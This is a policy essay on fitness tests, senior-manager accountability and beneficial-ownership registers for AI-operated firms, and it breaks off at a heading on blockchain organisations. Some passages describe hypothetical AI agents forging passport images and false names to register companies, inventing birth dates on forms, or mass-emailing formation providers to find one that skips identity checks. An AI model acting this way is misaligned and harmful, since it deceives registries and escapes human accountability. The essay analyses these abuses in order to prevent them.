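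A British buyer who fails to give notice commits a crime and can be fined. One who goes ahead after the regulator has objected faces up to two years in prison. The buyer still owns the shares, but the regulator can issue a restriction notice that freezes the votes, blocks dividends and makes any sale void. If its objection becomes final, it can ask a court to order a sale. The shares' owners receive the proceeds, less costs, so an unfit buyer loses control of the firm but not the value of the investment. EU countries must suspend the votes of a buyer who ignores an objection, or treat those votes as void or open to annulment.

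Freezing an owner's votes may not be enough at an AI-operated firm, because an owner who also holds the administrator password could keep changing the software's instructions without voting. A restriction notice for such a firm should also require the firm to revoke the owner's access to its systems.

### A fund raises its stake from 9% to 31%

Suppose a private-equity fund owns 9% of a British insurer whose software settles most claims. It buys another 3%, and a year later another 19%.

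| Stake | Threshold crossed | Approval | What the fund must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | None | Not needed, unless the fund has significant influence or acts with others | Nothing |
| 12% | 10% | Needed | Usually a short form with a declaration |
| 31% | 20% and 30% | Needed | The full form, and extra evidence about the fund |

A 9% stake might need approval if the regulator combines it with another holder's stake. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Prudential assessment of acquisitions and increases in control* (2024) gives the example of a 9% holder who has an agreement that a 2% holder will not vote. The regulator adds the two stakes together and treats each holder as controlling 11%.

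For a 12% stake, the PRA checks the fund's integrity by looking at criminal convictions, past regulatory action and refused licences. It also checks the people who direct the fund and those who ultimately own it. The PRA may ask for less evidence of competence if the fund is investing only for a return and will not influence the insurer. The fund could then raise its stake to just under 20% without seeking approval again.

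The purchase that takes the fund to 31% crosses two thresholds. Because the fund is a private-equity investor with 20% or more, the PRA is likely to ask how its earlier investments in financial firms performed, who makes its investment decisions, and what would make it sell. If the FCA does not authorise the fund, the fund must also describe its controls against money laundering. The PRA will want to trace the purchase money to its origin. If the fund is borrowing heavily, the PRA may ask for the loan agreements and for evidence that the fund can repay without depleting the insurer's funds. Anyone the fund plans to put in charge of the insurer must be fit and proper too. A foreign fund that has to answer questions could wait up to 90 working days, or about 18 weeks, for a decision.

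If the fund bought the extra 19% without approval and the PRA made a final objection, a court could order the fund to sell shares. The court must take account of the stake the fund could lawfully have held. Since the fund needed no new approval below 20%, it might have to sell slightly more than 11 percentage points.

On the day the fund's stake reached 31%, the insurer could replace its claims-settlement model without anyone needing approval under Part XII. The test also does little to establish whether the fund understands such a model. The PRA judges technical competence mainly by a buyer's experience of running financial firms. It also considers how complex the firm's activities are, so it could ask about software.

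The model's supplier can avoid the test. The Prudential Regulation Authority treats ownership of intellectual property that the firm relies on as a possible sign of significant influence, but under the Act only someone with shares or votes can be a controller. A supplier that could change how the insurer treats every claim would therefore not need approval if it had no shares or votes, though it might if it had 2% of the shares.

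### The Senior Managers Regime

Owners' fitness matters less if somebody else makes the decisions, so Britain tests senior managers separately. The Senior Managers Regime began with banks in 2016 and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms. Politicians wanted it because regulators had struggled after the 2008 financial crisis to hold senior bankers personally responsible for decisions that committees made or subordinates carried out.

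Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. Regulators also require firms to assign certain responsibilities, such as controls against financial crime, to a named person. When something goes wrong, the regulator can look up who was in charge of that part of the business.

The firm must assess whether each candidate is honest, competent and financially sound, and then obtain the regulator's approval before the person starts. Sudden vacancies are an exception. According to the FCA, since April 2026 a firm has had 12 weeks to apply for approval of a temporary replacement, who may do the job until the regulator decides. Previously, the firm had to obtain approval within 12 weeks. The change matters more to an AI-operated firm with only one or two senior managers, because its software could keep dealing with customers for months under someone no regulator had yet approved.

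Senior managers must also take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business is effectively controlled and follows the rules. If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can fine the manager or ban them from the industry, but only if it shows that the manager was responsible for the activity and did not take the steps that could reasonably be expected of someone in that position.

Regulators have broadened the fitness test in other ways, but they have not added a specific requirement to understand AI. Since September 2026, the assessment has covered bullying and harassment, even outside work, as the employment law firm Doyle Clayton explains. A bill before Parliament would make an AI requirement easier to add by moving much of the regime's detail from statute into the regulators' own rules, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026).

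### Reasonable steps when nobody reads the decisions

The FCA has consistently held that managers remain responsible when AI acts. Jessica Rusu, a senior FCA official, said in December 2025 that the regulator would use the regime to hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing by AI agents, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). Her colleague David Geale told a parliamentary committee that managers should be able to show they understood and controlled the risks in their area, and that no new type of senior manager was needed, according to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reported that the FCA repeated the point for AI agents on 24 November 2026.

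Some in the industry consider it too burdensome to hold managers accountable for systems they do not fully understand. The FCA replied that it is reasonable to expect some understanding, according to HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026). FD Capital's *AI, Accountability and SM&CR for Finance Leaders* describes a harder case, in which a manager relies on a model that changes weekly and contains parts the firm does not control. It adds that no enforcement case has yet set a precedent for overseeing AI.

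In January 2026 the same parliamentary committee recommended that the FCA publish practical guidance on individual accountability by the end of the year. In July the FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), led by an FCA executive director, concluded that the regulatory framework "remains sound", though the law firm Slaughter and May asked what happens once there is no human in the loop. The review also recommended that the FCA monitor the shift to autonomous models and adapt its rules.

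The promised guidance came out on 19 October. It gives examples of good and poor practice in governance, the treatment of customers and operational resilience, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). It also warns of "overreliance" on AI providers, as O'Hanlon reported in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (2026). David Rundle, a financial regulation lawyer, complained in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the guidance does little to clarify what the regulator expects.

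Existing practice provides part of an answer. PA Consulting points out that the regime has never required managers to do everything themselves, and it already allows for delegation, outsourcing and complex technology. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard argues from earlier cases about failed IT projects that managers must at least think carefully about what a new AI tool is for before adopting it.

The most useful precedent is probably the case of TSB, a British bank that moved its customers to a new IT platform in 2018 and left many of them unable to use their accounts. In 2023 the PRA fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank properly supervised its IT supplier, including by getting enough assurance that the supplier was ready. It did not expect him to have inspected the code. A manager who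 accepts a model developer's word that an update is safe could be in a similar position.

Reasonable steps would have to include sampling if a manager cannot read every decision. Suppose the invented claims firm's software settles 9,000 small claims a month. If staff check 300 claims at random and find no errors, the manager can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. There could still be up to 90 wrong decisions a month. At 15 minutes a claim, the check takes 75 hours. If the model changes every week, the old sample is weak evidence about the new version, and the firm needs about two full-time reviewers to repeat the check each time.

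A random sample can also miss errors that affect only a small group. Suppose the software wrongly refuses 20 claims a month from people with a rare illness. A sample of 300 would include none of those claims about half the time. The manager would also need tests aimed at customers likely to be treated badly, a limit on the size of claim the software may decide alone, and a way to reopen past decisions when someone finds an error.

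A manager can still be to blame when the model is too complicated to check, because the manager decides whether to use it. If nobody at the firm can tell whether the software is treating customers properly, the reasonable step may be to let it decide less. Regulators could make this much clearer by stating the minimum testing they expect for a given volume and type of decision.

### Refusals, withdrawals and fines

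Formal refusals of buyers appear to be rare, partly because buyers who expect to fail can withdraw before one is issued. The PRA encourages buyers to talk to it before they give notice, particularly in complex cases, and it must send a warning notice before it formally objects.

Of 1,000 hypothetical investors who consider buying into a regulated firm, 50 give up when they see what they would have to disclose, 30 withdraw after a discouraging conversation, and the regulator formally refuses two. The test has stopped 82 buyers, but the refusal rate among the 950 who approached the regulator is only about 0.2%. These figures would not show whether the 82 were dishonest or merely disliked paperwork, or how many unfit buyers got through.

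A fitness test that applies only when someone buys shares can also miss an owner who becomes unfit afterwards. In 2016 the European Central Bank opposed a large stake in Banca Mediolanum, an Italian bank, held by Silvio Berlusconi's company Fininvest, because Berlusconi had a conviction for tax fraud. The European Court of Justice annulled the decision in 2024. It found that Fininvest had not made a new acquisition, because it had already held its stake through a parent company that later merged into the bank. British law partly fills this gap because it lets the regulator object to an existing controller on the same grounds as a new one.

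There have also been few fines under the Senior Managers Regime. Before the Abarca case, the best-known was in 2018, when the two regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify a whistleblower. So few cases could mean that managers behave well, that regulators find it hard to prove a failure to take reasonable steps, or that regulators put little effort into trying. There is some evidence that the regime deters misconduct, though it comes from firms answering their own regulator. In a survey the PRA published in 2020, about 95% of firms said the regime had improved individuals' behaviour.

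The counts are even less informative about AI-operated firms. In a conventional firm, employees often report misconduct or can testify about what a manager knew. A firm with few employees has fewer potential witnesses, so its regulator would depend more on records of who changed the software and what test results they saw.

### Questions for the owners of an AI-operated firm

A fitness test for these firms could keep the existing checks on honesty and finances and add questions about the AI system. An owner can easily answer yes to "Do you understand your AI?", so each answer needs evidence that an inspector can check.

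| Question | Evidence | Reason to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Does the owner understand what the system does and how it fails? | An interview about actual errors, without advisers answering | The owner cannot describe any serious error or its cause |
| Who can change the system? | Access records and the supplier's contract | Someone outside the test can change decisions without the firm's knowledge |
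| Can the firm stop it? | An unannounced drill, including what happens to customers afterwards | It keeps acting after the stop order, or customers lose an essential service |
| Can the firm pay for its errors? | Capital, insurance and a costed worst case | A plausible error costs more than the firm could pay |
| How has the owner dealt with earlier failures? | Incident reports and compensation records from other firms | The owner hid failures or left victims unpaid |
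| Who takes over if the responsible person leaves? | A named deputy with working access | Nobody else can stop the system |

Whether the firm could pay compensation needs particular care, because one fault can affect many customers at once. Suppose an AI-operated firm gives pension advice to 2,000 people a month. A faulty update makes a tenth of the advice unsuitable, and the firm takes three months to notice. If each of the 600 affected customers loses £1,500, the firm owes £900,000. With £100,000 of its own money and £500,000 of insurance, it would be £300,000 short. A regulator could require more insurance, quicker checks or fewer customers until the firm had a track record. Delaware's draft bill addresses the problem with a capital requirement.

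Not every owner should have to answer every question. A pension fund with a 12% stake and no say in the business has no reason to know how to shut down the software, and requiring it to know would drive away useful capital. The regulator could examine the honesty and finances of everyone who owns more than 10%, as it does now, and put the questions about the system to the owners who can direct it and to the responsible person. An owner who lacks technical knowledge could rely on an expert if the expert has the authority to stop the system and the owner cannot dismiss them without telling the regulator.

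Testing should also continue after the purchase. When a firm reports a change that its licence requires it to disclose, such as a new model, the regulator could repeat the relevant questions. If it did this for every small update, though, it would soon be approving thousands of changes that make no difference to customers.

### Testing the system as well as its owner

One objection to these tests is that a fit owner may still run a bad model. An honest, wealthy and experienced insurer can deploy software that misreads medical records. The objection is right about accuracy, because none of the checks on a buyer's reputation or finances measures how often software makes mistakes.

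The natural reply is to test the system separately, and the FCA has begun to help firms do so through AI Live Testing, a programme for firms that are ready to use AI on real customers. In 2025 the FCA planned two groups of about five to ten firms each, though it said it might take more. The Mills Review recommended that the FCA expand the AI Lab, which runs the programme. But the FCA supervises tens of thousands of firms, so for now firms would have to do most of the testing themselves or pay independent testers to do it.

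Testing the software separately would improve on the present rules, but it cannot replace examining the owners. A test measures one version of the system on a chosen set of cases. Suppose two firms use the same model and both get 99% of the test cases right. One owner investigates complaints and compensates the customers the software failed. The other deletes the records and, a month later, instructs the software to refuse more claims. The test scores would not reveal this difference, but a check of how each owner had treated customers at earlier firms might have.

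A regulator should require both the owner and the software to pass their tests. A reputable owner does not make software that gives dangerous advice safe to use, and a dishonest owner could change the software's instructions after it passes. If money is short, the regulator should decide how to divide it between the two tests based on what the software does. Testing the software is better value when the task is narrow and the answers can be checked, as in calculating a benefit. The owner's honesty and finances matter more when an AI manager has wide discretion over spending, hiring and contracts, because no set of test cases could cover most of what it might do.

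## Tracing the people behind the firm

A regulator must identify a firm's owner before testing them, and identification can take months if the shares belong to a company that belongs to another company abroad. Disclosure rules require the firm, rather than the regulator, to trace this chain and name the beneficial owners at the end of it. Where these rules apply, they cover firms in any line of business, from an AI-run gift shop to a bank.

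### The international standard

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets international standards against money laundering. Its Recommendation 24, tightened in March 2022, requires countries to ensure that investigators can quickly find out who owns and controls a company. The FATF's *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership for Legal Persons* (2023) defines a beneficial owner as a human being who ultimately owns or controls the company, so an AI agent cannot be one, however many decisions it makes.

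A company, or a bank that is checking a customer, usually searches in three steps:

1. It looks for people whose shares or votes, held directly or through other companies, reach a threshold. Each country sets its own, up to a maximum of 25%.
2. It looks for people who control the company by other means, such as shares with extra votes, the power to appoint most senior managers, a loan agreement or family ties.
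3. If it finds nobody, it records a senior manager and states that this person is a manager.

The senior manager gives investigators somebody to contact, but may not know who the real owners are. The Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against financial secrecy, has long objected to naming a manager instead. Its *Drilling down to the real owners* (2020) also points out that under FATF's 2012 text, a search moved to the second step only if the first found nobody. It could therefore stop at a shareholder with 30% and miss a lender who directed the firm. Under the newer guidance, anyone with ultimate control counts, whatever their stake, though FATF concedes that routine filings will seldom reveal informal control.

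### A stake that multiplies to 24%

Suppose Ana owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 40% of an AI-operated firm. Many small investors own the rest. Multiplying 60% by 40% gives Ana 24% of the firm, so a country that applied a 25% threshold only to the multiplied figure would not name her as a beneficial owner. But she decides how the holding company votes its 40%, and no other investor has nearly as many votes.

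The European Union's 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation does cover Ana, but only by combining two tests. The ownership test requires a stake of at least 25% in the firm, calculated by multiplying the stakes along each ownership chain and adding the results. Ana falls just short. The control test requires 50% plus one of the shares or votes at every level. Ana fails this test too because, although she has a majority in the holding company, it does not have a majority in the firm.

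Article 54 of the regulation closes the gap by covering anyone who controls a company that has an ownership interest in the firm. Ana controls the holding company, whose 40% stake is above the 25% threshold, so she is a beneficial owner. The article also covers anyone who owns 25% or more of a company that controls the firm. If Ben owned 30% of a holding company that owned 60% of the firm, he would be a beneficial owner even though his multiplied stake is only 18%.

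The regulation will replace different national methods. Deloitte Legal's *The EU-wide unified system for the determination of beneficial owners* explains that Germany currently looks for a shareholder with more than 25% of the firm and, if that shareholder is a company, for a person who controls more than half of it. Germany does not multiply stakes. The table assumes that votes match shares and that nobody has other means of control.

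| Person's stake in the holding company | Holding company's stake in the firm | Multiplied stake | EU regulation | Current German law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 24% | Named, because the person controls a large shareholder | Named |
| 30% | 60% | 18% | Named, because the person has a large stake in the controller | Not named |
| 45% | 60% | 27% | Named, because the multiplied stake is large enough | Not named |
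| 45% | 40% | 18% | Not named | Not named |

Ana probably could not remove herself from the record by splitting her investment between two holding companies, each with 20% of the firm. If she owned 60% of both, her multiplied stake would still be 24% and neither company would reach 25% alone, but Article 54 covers interests held "individually or cumulatively". Selling shares in the original holding company until she had 45% would work better. On shares alone, she would then no longer appear in the record, although she might still get her way if the other shareholders rarely voted or if her brother owned another 10%.

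The firm would then have to consider control by other means. The regulation defines control as the possibility of exercising significant influence and imposing relevant decisions. Its examples include vetoes, decisions about how to distribute profits, family relationships and the use of nominees. The regulation does not mention software, but its list of examples is not exhaustive, so the firm should probably also name anyone who can rewrite its AI's instructions without consent, even if they own no shares.

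### Five equal owners and an AI manager

Suppose five people each own 20% of an LLC, and an AI agent makes all its day-to-day business decisions. The owners have no agreement to vote together, and none of them alone can veto a decision or change the agent. A country with a 20% threshold would name all five. In a country with a 25% threshold, nobody would meet either the ownership test or the control test.

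Under the EU regulation, the firm must then file a statement that it has no beneficial owner, give its reasons, and keep a record of how it searched. It must also give the details of every human senior manager, defined as the executive members of the management body and the people responsible for day-to-day management. Most firms have at least one such person, but here an AI does the day-to-day management, and if the LLC has no board, nobody fits either description. The regulation does not specify what such a firm should file instead.

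Whether the last step identifies a person depends on the firm's legal form. British law requires every company to have at least one human director, so there would be someone to report, as there would be in a Delaware corporation. An LLC in a state with looser rules might have nobody to report.

This firm does have five owners, who would be easy to find in its list of members. A legislature could require any firm that reports no beneficial owner to file that list. FATF already expects companies to keep a register of their shareholders or members, so filing it should take little extra work. Andres Knobel, who leads the Tax Justice Network's research on beneficial ownership, goes further. He argues that governments should treat companies with no declared beneficial owner as high-risk and investigate all their shareholders, because the owners may have deliberately divided the shares to stay below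 the threshold.

A lower threshold would help less. The EU regulation lets the European Commission set one, normally no higher than 15%, for types of company that carry a greater risk of money laundering. The Commission has until July 2029 to assess those types of company. A threshold of 15% would cover all five owners, but seven owners with just over 14% each would fall below it.

### The rules in late 2026

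The United States has largely stopped collecting this information. From January 2024, the Corporate Transparency Act required many American companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime unit (Weber and Issar 2026, *FinCEN Finalizes Rule Limiting Ownership Reporting Requirements to Foreign Filers*). In March 2025 FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States. In August 2026 the Treasury announced that the exemption was permanent and that FinCEN would delete the data it had collected on Americans (U.S. Treasury 2026, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*). The Treasury described reporting as a burden on millions of law-abiding business owners.

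Only foreign companies that register to do business in the United States must still report their owners to FinCEN, and they don't have to report American owners. An AI-managed LLC formed in Wyoming therefore reports nobody, even if its owner lives in another country. The owner may have to identify themselves to a bank if the firm opens an account.

The EU regulation applies from 10 July 2027. Companies will have to collect the names of their beneficial owners within 28 days of formation, report any change within 28 days and check the information every year. The regulation also covers some companies formed outside the EU. The Wyoming LLC would have to name its owners to a European register before buying a building in the EU or signing a public contract there, although it does not have to name them to FinCEN at home.

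In 2018 the EU gave the public the right to search beneficial ownership registers. The European Court of Justice struck this down in November 2022 as a violation of the rights to privacy and data protection, according to Transparency International EU's *EU legislative framework on beneficial ownership* (2026). People outside government and the regulated professions must now generally show a legitimate interest to search them.

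The Court of Justice of the European Union went further on 3 September 2026, in a case brought by 17 minority shareholders of a Latvian company. It ruled that EU law does not allow a country to give the public unconditional online access to shareholders' personal data (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-798/24*, 2026). In another case this year, the Court accepted an Italian system that opens ownership records to people who can show a real and specific legal interest, Courthouse News reported.

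Knobel replies that legitimate-interest tests tend to fail in practice. When Argentina's commercial registry adopted one for shareholder records, it turned away journalists and legislators investigating a former vice-president, and they had to go to court. He also cites a 2025 finding by Transparency International that such access was not working properly in most EU countries. The Court answers that fighting money laundering is a job for authorities, banks and lawyers, and that practical difficulties in judging requests do not justify opening the data to everyone.

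The Court's reasoning is easier to accept for a passive investor with a 1% stake than for someone who controls a business that deals with the public. It also relies on authorities having enough staff to investigate. Outsiders may matter more for exposing the hidden owners of AI-operated firms, which have few employees who could report them. A customer cheated by an AI-run shop in the EU might have to prove a legitimate interest before learning whom to sue.

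Britain still lets anyone search its register for free. Its shareholding threshold is more than 25%, while the EU's includes stakes of exactly 25%. A company with four equal owners would therefore report all four in the EU, but in Britain it would report none of them based on their shares alone.

Since November 2025, Britain has also required directors and registered controllers to verify their identities. Companies House, which runs the register, phased in the checks over the following year. Its *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026) explains that the checks should make it harder to control a company under a fake or stolen identity.

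By 11 November 2026, 88.1% of companies had met the verification requirements linked to their annual confirmation statement, and another 11.4% were on a route towards compliance or enforcement (Salvador, 2026, *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments*). The Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) announced the first prosecutions in September.

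### How accurate the records are

*Global Shell Games* (2014), by Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, reports the best-known test of businesses that set up companies for clients. The researchers posed as 21 invented consultants and sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 of these businesses in 182 countries, asking for help in forming a company confidentially. They varied the details at random, so that some customers seemed to come from low-risk countries and others from places associated with corruption or terrorism. Some mentioned the international rules, and some offered to pay extra for secrecy.

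Under the international standard, providers were supposed to ask for certified proof of identity. They did not ask for it in 48% of their replies, and in 22% they asked for no identity documents. Providers that received a reminder of the rules were no more careful, while those offered extra money asked for certified documents less often. Providers in tax havens complied more often than those in rich countries such as the United States.

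The researchers did not buy any companies, so some providers might have asked for documents later. The percentages also leave out providers that never replied, some of which may have been refusing. Many countries have changed their rules since then, so the results are poor evidence of current rates. But the method would suit an AI agent, which can send thousands of emails at almost no cost. If 22% of the providers that reply still ask for no documents, and providers behave independently, an agent that received ten replies would have about a 92% chance of finding at least one.

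Registers have had similar problems. Transparency International's *Verifying the beneficial owner of companies* describes a 2018 analysis of the British register by the campaign group Global Witness. More than 9,000 companies had owners who each supposedly controlled over 100 companies, a sign that many of the names could be false. More than 10,000 companies named a foreign company as their beneficial owner, although the law normally requires a human being. Of those, 73% had links to secrecy jurisdictions, which make it easy to conceal ownership.

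*Beneficial Ownership Verification* (Knobel, 2021) lists other faults in unverified data. Over 300,000 companies claimed to have no beneficial owner, and more than 400 belonged to circular structures, in which companies own one another. The data also contained 500 ways of writing "British". Some of the 300,000 claims may have been correct, since a company with five equal owners has nobody above the 25% threshold. But without checks, an investigator cannot tell which ones.

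Other countries have the same problem. FATF's guidance reports that only 9% of the countries it and its regional partners had assessed were effective at preventing the misuse of companies, the lowest score for any of its goals.

Britain's new identity checks should remove many invented people from the register, but they do much less to catch real people who pose as owners. FATF treats a person's identity and their status as a beneficial owner as separate facts to verify, and the British compliance figures count mainly the identity checks. If 100 companies each named as their controller a director's cousin who had passed the identity check but owned nothing, all 100 would count as compliant. To measure the register's accuracy, an auditor would have to take a random sample of companies and compare the named owners with bank records, contracts and payments.

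Knobel traces the errors to weak incentives. People tell a land registry the truth because registration protects their ownership of a house. A shareholder who leaves a false name on a beneficial-ownership register can still vote, collect dividends and enjoy limited liability, so only fear of a penalty encourages honesty.

Knobel proposes making owners liable for a company's unpaid debts in proportion to their stakes. If a company with $1,000 does $50,000 of damage, five equal owners would each owe $9,800 of the shortfall. Creditors would then want to know who the owners were before they dealt with the company. The rule would also discourage strangers from investing, because they would risk more than they had put in. A poor or fictitious owner still could not pay. Knobel acknowledges that the idea needs more work to avoid unintended consequences. A milder version would let only registered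 owners vote or receive dividends. In an AI-managed firm, blocking dividends would probably matter more than blocking votes, because the AI can keep trading whether or not anyone votes.

### Companies with no human behind them

These registers rest on the assumption that a human is hiding behind every false entry. In May 2025, Knobel argued in *When AI runs a company, who is the beneficial owner* that this may stop being true. He distinguishes people who remain in control while using AI to invent an identity or register companies in bulk from those who register a company and leave an AI to control it. In his most extreme case, someone only asks an AI to make money, and the AI decides to form companies and runs them itself.

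*AI, human accountability and company ownership* (Knobel, ACAMS Today, 2025) describes how an AI agent might acquire a company without being asked to. A person asks the agent to design the most appealing shoe, and it decides to sell shoes to find out whether people like them. To do that it needs a company and a bank account, so it gives a false name, fabricates a picture of a passport and registers a company online. It could instead buy a shelf company, which somebody else has formed and kept ready for sale. The person who asked for the design would own no shares and might not know that the company existed.

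Such a company would weaken two of the law's usual remedies. Prison does not deter a program, and an agent could create hundreds of companies with limited liability and no director or owner for a court to pursue. Knobel adds that these companies may already exist, because hardly anyone checks and few countries have public registers of company owners.

Existing evidence suggests that his scenario is possible but does not show that it has happened. Open Ownership, a non-profit that helps governments build registers, reports in *Predictions and facts* that there is no known precedent for an AI owning and controlling a company without human involvement. It expects AI to be used in more ordinary ways, such as forging documents or filling in forms. No agent in Andon Labs' December trial had to form a company of its own, but the one that invented birth dates for sign-up forms might have done the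 same at a company registry.

Knobel compares such companies with circular structures. In his example, John forms Company A, uses it to form Company B, and then transfers his shares in A to B. He still signs the contracts and manages the bank accounts, so an investigator can identify him through the control test. If he gave those tasks to an AI agent and stopped being involved, an investigator using the test might find nobody, as might happen with an LLC that had lost its last member.

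Knobel's first proposal was to count anyone who benefits from the company as a beneficial owner. People who set up AI-run companies will usually want the money, so following it should often lead to them. Colombia already considers benefits such as a right to dividends. The EU regulation partly does the same, since its ownership test includes a right to 25% or more of the profits.

Taken literally, though, his definition covers any human who benefits "in some way", which could include the firm's landlord, its employees and the shareholders of the company that supplies its model. A drafter could limit it to people who receive profits, or payments well above the market price for what they supply. The narrower definition would still fail if the agent spent everything it earned on computing and advertising, because there would be no profit to trace.

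### At least one verified human

Knobel makes a simpler proposal in *AI, human accountability and company ownership*, published in ACAMS Today. Every company would need at least one human whose existence an official had confirmed in person, and who would be liable if no other human was involved. A police station or a bank could carry out the check. A country could also require this person to live there, and could ask a licensed professional to confirm the check. The check would be repeated whenever the company changed hands, so that an AI agent could not buy a shelf company after a human had passed the check. Knobel would suspend remote company formation until countries find a reliable way to check people by video.

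The rule would reverse years of effort to make forming companies easier. EU law requires member countries to let people form at least private limited companies online, and a founder in Estonia can finish in under two hours. Suppose a country forms 500,000 companies a year and another 300,000 change hands. If each check takes two hours of a person's time, worth $30 an hour, and costs the office $20, the total is $64 million a year. That is $80 per check, which most businesses could afford. The cost would be much higher for someone who lives far from an office or has a disability that makes travel difficult.

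A government could save money by checking each person once and issuing an identifier to use for every company. But the person could give the identifier to an agent, or a thief could steal it, so the government would be less sure who was using it. Repeating the check at every change of ownership would be impractical for a listed company, because its shares change hands all day. A government could instead repeat it only when the company replaces its named human or comes under a new controller.

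The case for requiring an in-person visit depends on how well remote checks work. Open Ownership warns that generative AI makes forged documents much easier to produce and might defeat facial recognition. It suggests in-person checks as one response, possibly done by outside agents, but notes that they cost more than digital ones. Before choosing, a government could hire testers to submit 1,000 false identities to its remote system. If 30 got through, an AI agent would need about 33 attempts for each success, which would not stop it. If none got through, closing the online route for everyone would be hard to justify, at least until forgery tools improved.

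Knobel presents the proposal as a simple solution to a science-fiction problem. But requiring at least one human would also make circular structures and invented directors harder to use. Those abuses already exist, and curbing them could justify part of the cost even if no AI agent ever formed a company alone.

Liability is harder to design than the identity check. If the named person owes everything that the company cannot pay, careful people with a house and savings will refuse the position unless they control the company. People with nothing to lose will accept it, and a victim would collect very little from them. The law could instead limit the liability to a fixed sum, such as $100,000, and require insurance or a deposit to cover it. An insurer would have to assess the company before insuring it. These requirements would also raise the cost of starting an honest small business, so they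 would make most sense for AI-managed firms without another human director or manager.

### Hired nominees

A nominee is a person who appears on the record as owner or director but acts for someone else. Nominees can be legal, and some are used for ordinary commercial reasons, but they are also a common way to hide an owner. Knobel recognises that an AI agent might recruit a nominee remotely to visit the office and form a company. He sees some benefit even then, because at least one human would be involved.

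That benefit may be small. A nominee who found the job online might know only an email address and the account that paid them. The police could find and question the nominee but might not be able to trace anyone else. The fee could also be low compared with what the company can earn. Someone who charged each of 100 companies $500 a year would make $50,000. If the law let each person be the minimum human for no more than five companies, the same fee would bring in at most $2,500. But a hidden owner could pay more or hire more people.

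The EU regulation requires nominee shareholders and directors to tell the company whom they act for and who the beneficial owners of that person or company are. The company must report this to the central register. The duty has no minimum stake, which matters because a hidden owner can divide shares among several nominees. Tax Justice Network's *Strong on risks, loose on solutions* (2022) gives the example of a man who owns half of a company through five nominees with 10% each, none of whom reaches a 25% threshold. The group objected to a footnote in FATF's draft guidance that would have let countries exempt nominees with such small stakes, and wanted nominee shareholders banned.

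The EU definition of a formal nominee arrangement may not cover an AI agent that instructs a nominee. It describes a contract in which a "legal entity or natural person" gives the instructions, and an agent is neither. If the agent acts for a company, the nominee must name that company and trace its owners, but if it acts for nobody, there may be no nominator to disclose, and the nominee could truthfully say so. A drafter could close this gap by requiring nominees to disclose any instructions they receive from software, who operates the software if they know, and the source of the nominees' own pay.

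Disclosure still depends on the nominee's honesty. Knobel suggests using licensed providers because they have more to lose than a stranger hired online, but they may be no more reliable. *Global Shell Games* found, using test emails, that many company-formation businesses skipped required checks. Regulators could send similar emails every year and suspend any business that agreed to form a company without identifying anyone.

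At an AI-managed firm, an inspector could also ask the named person the fitness-test questions about stopping and changing the system. A nominee with only an email address would fail, but a better-prepared one might pass and still take orders from a hidden owner. The inspector would therefore also need to check where the firm's profits went.

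## Creating a company form for AI-managed firms

Ownership records help only if a firm has an owner. A legislature that creates a new type of company can decide who may own one, how it may change hands and what happens if the owner disappears. Delaware has drafted a company form for AI-managed firms, and Arbel and colleagues have proposed another. Both follow an older argument that ordinary company law already lets software run a firm that nobody owns.

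### The zero-member company

In 2014 Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, described how a person could use an LLC to give a program most of the legal powers of a company:

1. The person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement, the LLC's internal rulebook, under which the LLC does whatever a particular program decides.
3. The person transfers money or other property to the LLC.
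4. The person withdraws and nobody takes their place.

If this works, the LLC still exists as a legal person that can hold property and sign contracts, but all its decisions are made by a program that is not a legal person.

The last step is doubtful because many states base their LLC laws on a uniform act under which an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern argued that the operating agreement can change this rule. The act lists the provisions an agreement may not alter, and the 90-day rule is not among them. Another version avoids the problem by using two LLCs that own each other, so neither ever lacks a member.

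Critics such as the lawyer Matthew Scherer replied that courts would not accept the device. The purpose of these laws gives them a good argument. An operating agreement is an agreement among members, so it is odd for one to govern a company without members. A legislature that provided for an LLC to dissolve when it has no members also probably did not mean to let a memberless one do business forever. Bayern answered in 2019 that LLC law is flexible enough to allow other methods if a court rejects this one.

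No court appears to have decided the question. A judge would probably hear of such a company only after it had failed to pay someone, and by then it might have been operating for years. The state would be unlikely to notice sooner, because most American companies no longer have to report their owners to the federal government.

Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, warned against Bayern's device in his 2018 article *Algorithmic Entities*. He argued that companies without human controllers would do best in crime and terrorism, where having nobody to punish is the greatest advantage. A company would also give the program an identity, so people who dealt with it might never learn that no human was in charge. LoPucki doubted that any one government could stop this, because companies can easily move their legal home and governments compete for the fees companies pay.

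Nobody has documented a criminal company of this kind, so the first part of his warning is still a prediction. The pressure he describes in the second part already exists. Taxes and fees on companies bring Delaware more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, according to Spotlight Delaware. Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez told a meeting in June that a new company form would be "a huge benefit" to those revenues.

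### State laws against AI personhood

Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. These laws would do little against a zero-member LLC, because the LLC is the legal person and the AI only makes the LLC's decisions. An Idaho court could hold that an AI cannot own a bank account and still find that the account belongs to the LLC.

Banning AI systems from holding company office would address the problem more directly. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would bar them from serving as a director, officer or manager of any company, and from owning property. A firm could still evade the ban by appointing a human manager who approved all the AI's decisions, and the ban would not require a company to have an owner.

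### Company forms for blockchain organisations

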